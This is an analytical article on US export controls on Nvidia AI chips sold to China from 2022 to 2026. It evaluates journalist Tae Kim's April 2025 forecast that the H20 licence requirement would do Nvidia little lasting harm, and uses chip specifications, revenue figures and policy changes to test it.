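# Tae Kim on US chip export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

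## Who is Tae Kim, and which chips could Nvidia sell to China?

Tae Kim is a technology journalist and the author of *The Nvidia Way* (December 2024), a history of Nvidia. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first used for video games and now do much of the world's AI computing. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit which GPUs Nvidia may sell to China. These rules forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the chip rules and issues the licences.

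Before becoming a journalist, Kim was a management consultant and then an investment analyst for a fund of funds and a multibillion-dollar technology hedge fund, according to Roush (2026), in *Kim departs Barron’s to write Nvidia Substack*. His first job in financial journalism was at Yahoo Finance. He then worked at CNBC and Barron's, wrote a technology column at Bloomberg Opinion, and returned to Barron's as a senior writer. He reported his book *The Nvidia Way* in about a year. In February 2026 he left Barron's to start Key Context, a newsletter on Nvidia, AI and technology, and to work on a second book. His degree is in history, and in *About Tae* he concedes that he "won't beat PhD engineers on technical details", but he offers judgement about businesses.

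Kim writes mainly for investors. He says of the AI building boom, "I write to help readers understand it and profit from it." In *Tae’s New Substack Launches TODAY*, he promises paying subscribers five to ten "bull/bear calls" a year (arguments that a share will rise or fall) and breakdowns of company earnings. Many of the readers whose testimonials he prints thank him for money they made, in one case more than $56,500 in two months, though he says he owns no individual US technology stocks himself. Such readers will naturally ask how much revenue an export rule will cost Nvidia, how soon, and whether the market has overreacted. Those questions are separate from whether the rule slows Chinese AI, whether it should, and whether it is good for the United States.

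### The 2022 rules, the A800 and the H800

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" over rivals in technologies such as AI. The chip rules came out the next month. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that the rules were based on the premise that AI capability comes from raw processing power and the ability to connect many chips. BIS therefore measured both.

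According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, a chip fell under the controls if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, the A100, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. The newer H100 performs about 990 trillion, for a score near 15,800.

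The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so a chip with slow enough connections was legal however fast it computed. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections and left the processors unchanged. Gregory Allen described in testimony to the House science committee how it did this with the A100. Nvidia builds its chips with spare circuitry so that a manufacturing defect won't necessarily ruin the whole chip, and it can disable parts by blowing tiny fuses. It blew fuses that controlled the connection speed and sold the result as the A800, whose connections ran at 400 GB/s.

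The H800 was an H100 modified in the same way. *Where the Chips Fall* gives its connection speed as 300 GB/s, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), written by engineers who used the chip at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports a cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Nvidia also slowed the H800's calculations with 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

The slower connections required extra engineering from DeepSeek but did not stop it from training a leading model. A large model does not fit on one chip, and the chips training it have to exchange results constantly, so slow links can leave fast processors idle. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). During training, its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer across several chips and needs the most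 traffic between them. Instead, they gave different layers to different chips and scheduled the work so that data moved while the processors were computing. They also fitted each server with eight fast network cards to make up some of the lost bandwidth.

In early 2025, DeepSeek's models set off what Kim calls a trillion-dollar selloff, as investors feared they would lead to a glut of AI computing. Kim disputed this at the time, in an argument about demand for chips, and counts that among his successes. In Washington, the models also raised the question of why a Chinese company had been able to buy H800s at all.

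Nvidia could keep selling the A800 and H800 to China partly because the government was slow to act. Former officials told Allen that people inside the government understood by December 2022 that the two chips would defeat the policy, but the government didn't fix it until October 2023. By then, SemiAnalysis estimated, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

### The 2023 rules and the H20

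BIS announced the new rules on 17 October 2023. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), a law firm's memo, notes that they would cover the A800 and H800, chips made for China that fell just outside the earlier limits. BIS dropped the connection-speed test, kept the processing score and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a company could have sold customers large numbers of smaller chips, each with a modest score.

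After the change, a chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever its size. Between 1,600 and 4,800, the requirement depended on density, and a chip with a density between 1.6 and 3.2 needed a licence only if it scored at least 2,400. *Where the Chips Fall* oversimplifies this as a cut in the score limit from 4,800 to 1,600. The H800 scored above 15,000, so it needed a licence, and its slower connections no longer exempted it.

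The rules were due to take effect on 16 November, but the government told Nvidia to apply them from 23 October, according to TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023). Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.7% on the day of the announcement. The company told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was strong worldwide. In August 2022, by contrast, it had warned that the first restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk, according to Hetzner's *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023).

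On 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China and would start mass production within a month. The strongest was the H20. They described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures, and the H20's figures support this. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, or 32 points under the limit. It is a cut-down chip of the same Hopper generation as the H100, and if it has the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9.

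In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip companies against redesigning products around a "cut line" in a way that still let China do AI. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 stayed on sale until the government imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

Press accounts disagree about how far the H20 falls short of the H100, so the specifications are a better guide. The table's H800 and H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by engineers who run H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group. The H100's computing speed and memory bandwidth come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, and its connection speed comes from DeepSeek's engineers.

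| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | about 990 | 989 | 148 |
| Processing score under the rules | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,352 | 4,000 |
| Chip-to-chip connection speed (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

Nvidia limited each of the two China chips to meet the export rules in force at the time. The H800 has a full-speed processor but slow links. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but the same link speed, because BIS had stopped measuring links.

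The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, also because of what BIS chose to measure. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out that the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted processors but left high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips, largely unrestricted. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate component, but not memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

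### Why the H20 suits inference better than training

Training builds an AI model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Both consist mostly of multiplying numbers by the model's weights, the billions of values it has learned. They differ in how many times the chip can use a weight after fetching it from memory.

In training, the chip processes thousands of words at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory thousands of times. Memory can therefore keep up, and the processor's speed is the limit. On paper, it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100 in training (989 divided by 148). IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives a slightly smaller gap, "almost 6x", between the H20 and the H200. The H200 is a later chip with the same computing speed as the H100, and the US agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China.

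Inference is different because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every new token, the chip must read the weights from memory, and for a single user it does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte read. In the time it takes to read one byte, the H20 can do 37 operations and the H100 about 295. With one user, both chips therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and the one with faster memory generates tokens faster. The H20's memory bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's, which is close to the "over 20%" lead in running language models that Patel and his co-authors reported.

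The H20 loses that lead when it serves many users at once. A chip can use each weight once for all the users it is serving together, and in this simplified picture the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it not far beyond that. Ant Group's engineers saw similar saturation when they ran DeepSeek's R1 model on H20s. Going from 32 to 48 simultaneous requests per chip raised output by only 6%, from 675 to 714 tokens per second. The first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's prompt, also depends on the processor, because the chip handles all the words of the prompt at once. So the H20 is faster than the H100 at writing answers for a moderate number of users, but not necessarily at other kinds of inference. Even so, Zhang and colleagues reported that with careful engineering they met the response times normally expected of high-end chips,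 and Ant Group runs H20s at very large scale.

When BIS wrote its rules, it seemed reasonable to let China have a chip that was good at inference and poor at training. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank campaigning for tighter controls, argued that this had changed. Newer "reasoning" models improve their answers by generating long chains of intermediate text, which is inference. Developers also use inference to produce training data for the next model, and in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. IFP was right that inference had become part of building a leading model by 2025. Training and inference chips were never completely separate either. IFP cites Tencent's own reports as evidence that the company may have trained a large model on H20s, and estimated that China already had roughly a million of them.

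### What Kim wrote about the controls before 2025

No passage on the China rules, the A800 or the H800 has surfaced from *The Nvidia Way* or from Kim's columns of 2022 to 2024. *Nvidia's rise to the top*, his interview with Hickey about the book, covers Nvidia's work habits, its rivalry with Intel and its willingness to fund research for a decade before it becomes profitable, but not China. Kim does talk about connections between chips, in a story about business foresight. He praises Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for buying the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion, on the bet that AI work would one day spread across tens of thousands of servers.

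Kim's best-known warning about Nvidia from those years came in 2022, when he told investors that the company's fundamentals were weak before its share price fell 50%. He now cites rising inventories and a change in the cryptocurrency Ethereum that ended its miners' demand for graphics cards. His account leaves out the $400 million China risk that Nvidia disclosed that same year. But it is a few lines of self-promotion written years later, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about China at the time.

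## Why did Kim think the April 2025 restriction would do Nvidia little harm?

In *Nvidia Will Be Fine*, published in Barron's on 16 April 2025, Kim argued that the newest US restriction on chip sales to China would do Nvidia little lasting harm. The company had disclosed the restriction the day before. It now needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20s it held or had ordered.

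### What Nvidia disclosed

The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement on 9 April, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US law requires listed companies to file after important events. The requirement applied to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered in any of them. The government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but nobody outside the government knew how many licences it would grant, if any, as Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* noted.

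The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS had left both out of its 2023 thresholds. This time Nvidia could not get around the rule by reducing a chip's processing power.

The $5.5 billion was an inventory charge, the loss a company books when it can no longer sell goods as planned. It covered Nvidia's stock of H20s and its commitments to buy more from suppliers. It did not include the revenue Nvidia would now miss.

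### The argument of *Nvidia Will Be Fine*

Kim reasoned that the 2022 export rules had already limited the chips China could buy, so by 2025 Nvidia had a much smaller business there to lose. Colello (2025) put China's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 10%, down from 20%, in *Nvidia Stock*, a note for the research firm Morningstar published the same day as Kim's article.

Kim also argued that the H20 would become obsolete whether or not Washington restricted it. Nvidia keeps bringing out faster chips, but under a fixed performance ceiling it can't sell them to Chinese customers, so the best chip it can legally sell in China falls further behind with each generation. Kim cited Morgan Stanley's view that H20 sales would have dwindled anyway. If that is right, the April restriction cost Nvidia only a limited run of declining sales.

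Kim considered the near-term loss manageable, using Bank of America's estimate of 5% to 8% of calendar 2025 revenue and 6% to 10% of earnings per share. Kawa, in *Here’s how much the new China export curbs will hit Nvidia’s earnings*, quotes the bank's analyst, Vivek Arya, on how he reached that range. Arya considered two cases, in which the H20 made up 6% or 10% of Nvidia's sales for the year. His estimated revenue losses are about a fifth smaller than those shares, presumably because a fifth of Nvidia's financial year had passed by 9 April and the company kept the revenue from chips it had already sold.

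Earnings fall by a larger percentage than revenue because Nvidia's research costs and salaries stay the same when it sells fewer chips. In the quarter to April, excluding the charge, Nvidia made about 71 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales and spent 8 cents running the company, leaving 63 cents of operating profit. Losing an average dollar of sales lowers operating profit by the full 71 cents. Each 1% drop in revenue therefore cuts operating profit by about 1.13%, so a 5% to 8% drop in revenue cuts profit by roughly 6% to 9%, close to Arya's figures.

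Arya left "positive offsets" out of his estimate, meaning stronger sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chip generation at the time. Kim argued that these offsets would be large because demand outside China was strong. Other analysts agreed with him. Arya kept his "buy" rating and called the volatility an opportunity to buy more. Colello was less optimistic about the next few months. He cut his revenue estimate for the July quarter by 10% and assumed that sales to China would stay near zero. But he also raised his long-term forecast for developed markets, so he lowered his estimate of a share's value only from $130 to $125, or 4%, and still thought the shares were cheap.

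Lim's *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. Kim attributed part of the fall to disappointed hopes. The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions* (2025) describes reports on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang had dinner with President Trump. The government notified Nvidia of the restriction that same day, but investors didn't learn of it until the 15th. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) reportedly did not inform some of its major customers* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that some of Nvidia's major customers didn't know either.

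Kim's explanation fits the size of the fall reasonably well. Suppose that a lasting ban takes 6% to 10% off earnings and that the share price follows earnings. If investors had put the chance of a ban at 50%, the price would already have reflected half the damage, and the disclosure should have lowered it by another 3% to 5%. A fall of nearly 7% makes more sense if most investors had stopped expecting a ban. But they may also have overreacted, so the price alone can't show that Kim was right.

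### What the restriction cost Nvidia

Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the charge was $4.5 billion, less than it had warned, and that it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended on 27 April. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. In August, Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China for that quarter and about $650 million elsewhere. The table compares the two quarters, using Nvidia's May forecast for the July quarter's lost sales.

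| | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $44.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| H20 sales | $4.6 billion | about $0.65 billion |
| Revenue from everything else | $39.5 billion | $46.1 billion |
| H20 sales lost to the restriction | $2.5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Lost sales as a share of what revenue might have been | 5% | 15% |

A loss of 15% is well above the range that Kim quoted, although his range was for a whole year and the restriction had its full effect in the July quarter. Arya's higher case, which assumed that the H20 would bring in 10% of the year's revenue, was also too low for the months just before the ban. If Nvidia had shipped everything it planned to in the quarter to April, the H20 would have brought in $7.1 billion, or 15% of revenue.

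UBS's analysts had a similar problem. They worked back from the $5.5 billion charge to about $13 billion of H20 sales, or about 7% of the $182 billion then forecast for Nvidia's data-centre revenue. They presumably treated the charge as the cost of making the chips, which would be 42% of the selling price. By the end of July Nvidia had already lost $10.5 billion of H20 sales, with half of its financial year left.

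Kim's view of demand elsewhere held up better. Nvidia's revenue from everything except the H20 rose by $6.6 billion, or 17%, in one quarter, more than replacing the previous quarter's H20 sales. Total revenue was up 56% on a year earlier. Investors were still a little disappointed, and the shares fell 4% after the August results even though revenue had narrowly beaten Wall Street's forecast (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*).

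Nvidia's full-year figures can be compared with Bank of America's range. Kim gave the range for calendar 2025, while Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, but the difference is less than four weeks and Arya treated the two years as one. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year, up 65%. Without the $10.5 billion it lost by July, revenue might have been $226.4 billion. The loss from those months alone was 4.6% of that amount, just below the bottom of the range.

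The loss for the whole year depends on how many H20s China would have kept buying. At $8 billion a quarter until January, the lost sales would have totaled $26.5 billion, or about 11% of the year's potential revenue, above Arya's upper figure of 8%. If Morgan Stanley was right that sales were about to shrink, the total could easily have stayed within his range.

The effect on earnings can be estimated in a similar way, though more roughly. The charge reduced earnings per share for the quarter to April from $0.96 to $0.81. At the 58% gross margin consistent with UBS's figures, the $10.5 billion of lost sales would have added about another 20 cents after tax. Nvidia earned $4.77 a share over the year, excluding items such as stock-based pay, so the loss by July was about 7% of what it could have earned, already within Arya's range of 6% to 10%.

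The estimates Kim relied on were therefore probably a little low, at least for revenue, but his conclusion held because growth elsewhere was much larger than the loss. Data-centre revenue for the year was $193.7 billion, 6% above the $182 billion forecast. Without the H20s that Nvidia sold in the first half, it would still have been about $188 billion.

### Was the H20 about to become obsolete?

The main objection to Kim's argument is that Chinese companies badly wanted the H20, and for good reason. The think tank IFP made this case just before Nvidia's disclosure, counting more than $16 billion of pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million chips. Delivering them would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. The Reuters report gave a higher figure of around $18 billion for orders since the start of 2025. Hausenloy (2025) likewise argued in *Exporting H20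 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* that Nvidia had kept the H20 features that matter most for advanced AI, and that selling the chip let China deploy AI on a massive scale.

IFP based its case on the H20 being better than the H100 at inference, which companies now also used to develop new models. IFP also doubted that Nvidia could legally fill the orders, because existing rules barred the H20 from large Chinese supercomputers. To stay under the size limit, the three buyers would have had to spread their chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. That is implausible, because AI data centres work much better when the chips are together.

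All of this counts against Kim's claim that the H20 would become obsolete under a fixed ceiling. He was right if the H20 is compared with Nvidia's newer chips. By February 2026, Nvidia was advertising that its Blackwell Ultra chips performed up to 50 times better on work by AI agents than Hopper, the H20's generation. But a Chinese company that can't legally buy Blackwell has to compare the H20 with the other chips it can get. IFP reported that the best Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend 910C, would have about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have parts for only about a million of them. Until Huawei could make a better chip in large numbers, the H20 would keep its value in China however far it fell behind the chips sold in the United States.

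The ceiling was also less fixed than Kim's argument requires. Before April 2025, Nvidia could have given a successor to the H20 faster memory, which would have made it better at writing answers, without breaking any limit. The April requirement removed that option. The government can also raise the ceiling, as it did in December 2025 when it agreed to sales of the stronger H200.

Some of the demand may have been temporary, which would support Kim and Morgan Stanley's view. According to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, Chinese companies at first spurned Nvidia's export chips but ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Heise adds that many companies expected Trump to restrict the chip, which may have led them to order early. If they were stockpiling, Nvidia could not have counted on $8 billion a quarter for long. But DeepSeek's models also gave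 them a lasting reason to buy inference chips, and the order figures don't show how much of the rush was stockpiling.

If IFP was right about the H20, Nvidia lost more than Kim's sources estimated. Even so, Nvidia was not necessarily in trouble, and part of IFP's own case supports Kim on that. IFP argued that Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity, not customers, so each production slot it didn't use for an H20 could go to a chip for a buyer in the US or an allied country. This is a good argument about chips Nvidia had yet to make, but it doesn't apply to the H20s it had already built. Customers who could buy better chips had little use for those, and Nvidia sold only about $650 million of them outside China in the July quarter. A reader could agree with both sides, because IFP and Hausenloy were worried about what China could do with H20s, while Kim was judging what the loss of sales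 would do to Nvidia.

Nvidia was more pessimistic than Kim about the long term. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in May 2025 that China's market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion and that losing it would have a "material adverse impact" on the business, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia wanted the rules relaxed, so it had a reason to stress the harm. Kress and Kim also differed because Kim assumed that the ceiling would stay, in which case Nvidia could never have won most of that $50 billion with an ageing H20. Kress was counting sales that Nvidia could make only if Washington let it sell a competitive chip.

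Even on Kress's figure, Nvidia has since grown enough to bear the loss. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. A $50 billion annual market is worth $12.5 billion a quarter, so winning all of it would have raised Nvidia's revenue that quarter by about 11%. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

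## What happened after Washington let sales resume?

In July 2025, three months after restricting the H20, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again. In December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. But Nvidia has sold very few of either chip to China, mainly because the Chinese government discouraged or blocked the purchases. No comments by Kim on these events have turned up in Barron's, Key Context or his X account, @firstadopter. He may well have made some, since he offers paying subscribers one to three posts a week, but his April 2025 forecast can be checked without them.

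### The H20 and the 15% share

The news broke late on 14 July 2025. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, reported that Huang said he had won approval for H20 sales. Nvidia was more careful in its announcement, writing that it was applying for licences and that the government had assured it they would be granted. It also announced a new RTX PRO graphics chip for factories and logistics in China, and described the chip as fully compliant with the rules.

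The government began issuing licences that month. In August it added the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD hand over 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Kress told investors at the end of August that the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment, Fortune reported.

A regulation would have been hard to write because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has applied that ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the charge was based on the value of their cargo rather than the cost of the services they used. A 15% share of revenue is also based on value. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also prohibits fees for processing a licence application. The government could argue that the money was neither a tax nor a fee because Nvidia agreed to pay it, but that argument is weak when a company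 can't sell without agreeing. It was unclear who would sue, because Nvidia had the most obvious grounds but wanted the licences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some members of Congress were worried more broadly about Trump negotiating with China over the terms of export controls.

The legal question hardly mattered, because there was almost no revenue to share. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips instead. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the political obstacles cleared. It sold about $50 million, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million. In September Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying the new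 RTX PRO chip as well. Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* that by October Huang was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

*Back to the Future*, a note from the research firm Rhodium Group, explains why the plan misfired. The Biden administration had frozen the performance limit. The Trump administration wanted the limit to rise as the best American chips improved, so that China would stay behind but keep buying. That was close to US policy before October 2022. But the 2022 controls had sped up China's drive to make its own chips, and Beijing no longer wanted to depend on American ones. Some experts suspected instead that Beijing might be refusing the H20 to get something better, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

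### The H200 and the 25% duty

If it was a bargaining tactic, it worked on Washington. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government.

The government collects this money differently from the 15%. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and would normally reach a Chinese buyer without entering the United States. Under the new arrangement, each H200 goes through US territory for inspection and incurs a 25% import duty, Tom's Hardware explained. Nvidia then exports it to China. Trump imposed the duty in January 2026 under a 1962 trade law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds.

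Routing the chips through the United States gives the government a stronger legal position, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports. Customs officers also collect the money before a chip leaves for China, whereas the 15% depended on Nvidia handing over part of its sales revenue afterwards. A challenger could still argue that the duty is in effect an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to be re-exported.

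The duty is expensive for Nvidia. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company was asking about $27,000 for an H200. If that is also the value declared at customs, the duty is $6,750, compared with $4,050 under a 15% share. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75%, the chip costs $6,750 to make, so the duty would reduce the margin to 50% unless Nvidia could pass some of it on to the buyer.

BIS published its rule for these sales on 13 January 2026. Until then, it had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse a licence by default unless the applicant made a strong case for one. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* notes that the rule replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence, which BIS can refuse.

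The rule applies to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips exceed both limits. Nvidia had designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, so the highest score allowed for chips sold to China had risen almost ninefold. BIS requires an exporter to show that American customers can get enough of the chip, and limits the volume it sends to China to half of what it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test the chips.

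*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, found mixed signals in US policy. Washington was reopening H200 sales in the same month that members of Congress pushed to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips over the internet.

### How many H200s Nvidia shipped to China in 2026

Nvidia made no H200 sales to China in the first months of the year. On its February call, it told investors that the US had approved small amounts of the chips for China, but that it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether Beijing would let them in, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift.

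Prospects looked much better in March. Huang told reporters on the 17th that Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers, had received purchase orders, and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). PC Gamer relayed reports from Reuters and the Wall Street Journal that Chinese authorities had approved H200 imports. But in May Kress repeated that the licences had "yet to generate any revenue", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. The Daily Upside reported the same month that Beijing was refusing to approve the sales and had just blocked a gaming chip Nvidia had designed for China.

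These accounts are consistent because production, orders and deliveries are separate steps. Huang could truthfully say in March that Nvidia was preparing to make H200s for China, and also that its share of the market there was zero. Nvidia needed a US licence and a customer's order, but it still could not book a sale until Beijing let the chips in. Reports that Beijing had already done so probably either were premature or described an approval too narrow or conditional to produce deliveries by the end of April.

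The first deliveries came in the following quarter. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Kress said that H200s shipped to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89 billion, so these sales came to less than $890 million. The table shows them alongside Nvidia's total revenue.

| Quarter to | Total revenue | Sales of licensed AI chips to China |
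|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | none |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | at most about $50 million (H20) |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | no H200 revenue |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | no H200 revenue |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | under $890 million (H200) |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | no figure found |

Nvidia has not said how many chips it shipped. At $27,000 each, $890 million would buy about 33,000, though the true figure for the July quarter is probably lower. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies wanted more than two million H200s for 2026. By these figures, Nvidia had met less than 2% of that demand by late July, and the US government had collected at most about $220 million in duty. Kress added that the shipments were lowering the company's gross margin, as a 25% duty would.

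### The November 2026 rule and the hearings

While few chips were going to China directly, Washington turned to the indirect routes. A Chinese company can rent an Nvidia chip in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet, and a rule that covers only shipments to China doesn't stop this. Smugglers can also buy chips in a third country and send them on to China.

In November 2026 BIS announced a rule adding licensing checks for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for some remote use of chips in overseas data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

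Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reported that the rule endangered projects that depended on Chinese companies' demand for AI, and that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks. Enforcement is also a problem. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, and the government asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

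Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after reports that he had a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. US intelligence agencies have made no official finding on the suspicion, and Beijing rejects it. The episode intensified a debate over whether the US does enough to keep advanced chips from China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026).

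On 30 November, the day before Huang's first hearing in Congress, Nvidia announced new compliance measures. It will require "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power, to use a tool that verifies who is using its chips and where. It will also apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centres anywhere in the world that supply computing to restricted countries. And it promised to support efforts in Congress to limit which chips, and how many, companies can export to countries of concern. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, called this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser rules.

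Three House committees scheduled closed hearings with Huang, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a public one for 3 December. Stepansky reported that members of both parties were by then looking harder at Nvidia's influence in Washington, its approach to export controls and the Commerce Department's allegedly lax enforcement. Trump, who had publicly urged Huang's reinstatement, defended him, and White House officials played down any risk to national security.

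### How Kim's forecast held up

Kim's main conclusion in April 2025 was that Nvidia would be fine, and it has held up under a larger loss than the 5% to 8% of a year's revenue he was considering. Nvidia lost nearly all its sales of AI chips to China for well over a year, but its quarterly revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion. Investors kept worrying about China, though. The Daily Upside judged that the subject overshadowed Nvidia's May 2026 results, in which revenue rose 85%.

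His argument about demand elsewhere looks stronger now than when he made it. In August 2026 Kress said customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's business would double in the next financial year, but she expected it to grow only about 70% because the company could not get enough supplies, especially memory. The shortage strengthens IFP's point that Nvidia can serve other customers with the capacity it saves on China. It also means reopening the Chinese market would add much less to Nvidia's profits than the size of that market suggests.

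Kim wrongly expected the performance ceiling to stay where it was, but this mistake barely affected his conclusion. A higher ceiling should have left Nvidia better off than he predicted, but the company gained little because Beijing replaced Washington as the main obstacle to its sales in China.

The events also don't confirm Kim's view that H20 sales would have dwindled as the chip aged. US licensing and then Chinese pressure stopped sales before age could have much effect. The reported orders for two million H200s are some evidence against his view, because the H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 and Chinese companies still wanted it long after Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell. But the H200 is also far better for training, so its popularity doesn't prove that the H20 would have kept selling.

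It is not yet clear whether the harm will last. Nvidia warned on its February 2026 call that Chinese chip companies, newly funded by stock market listings, were making progress and could disrupt the industry worldwide over the long term. If they grow strong in a home market without Nvidia and then compete with it abroad, the damage will appear in Nvidia's sales outside China, probably not for years, so its growth so far doesn't rule this out. Even then, the April 2025 restriction would be only part of the cause, since China's push for its own chips began earlier and continued after Washington let sales resume.

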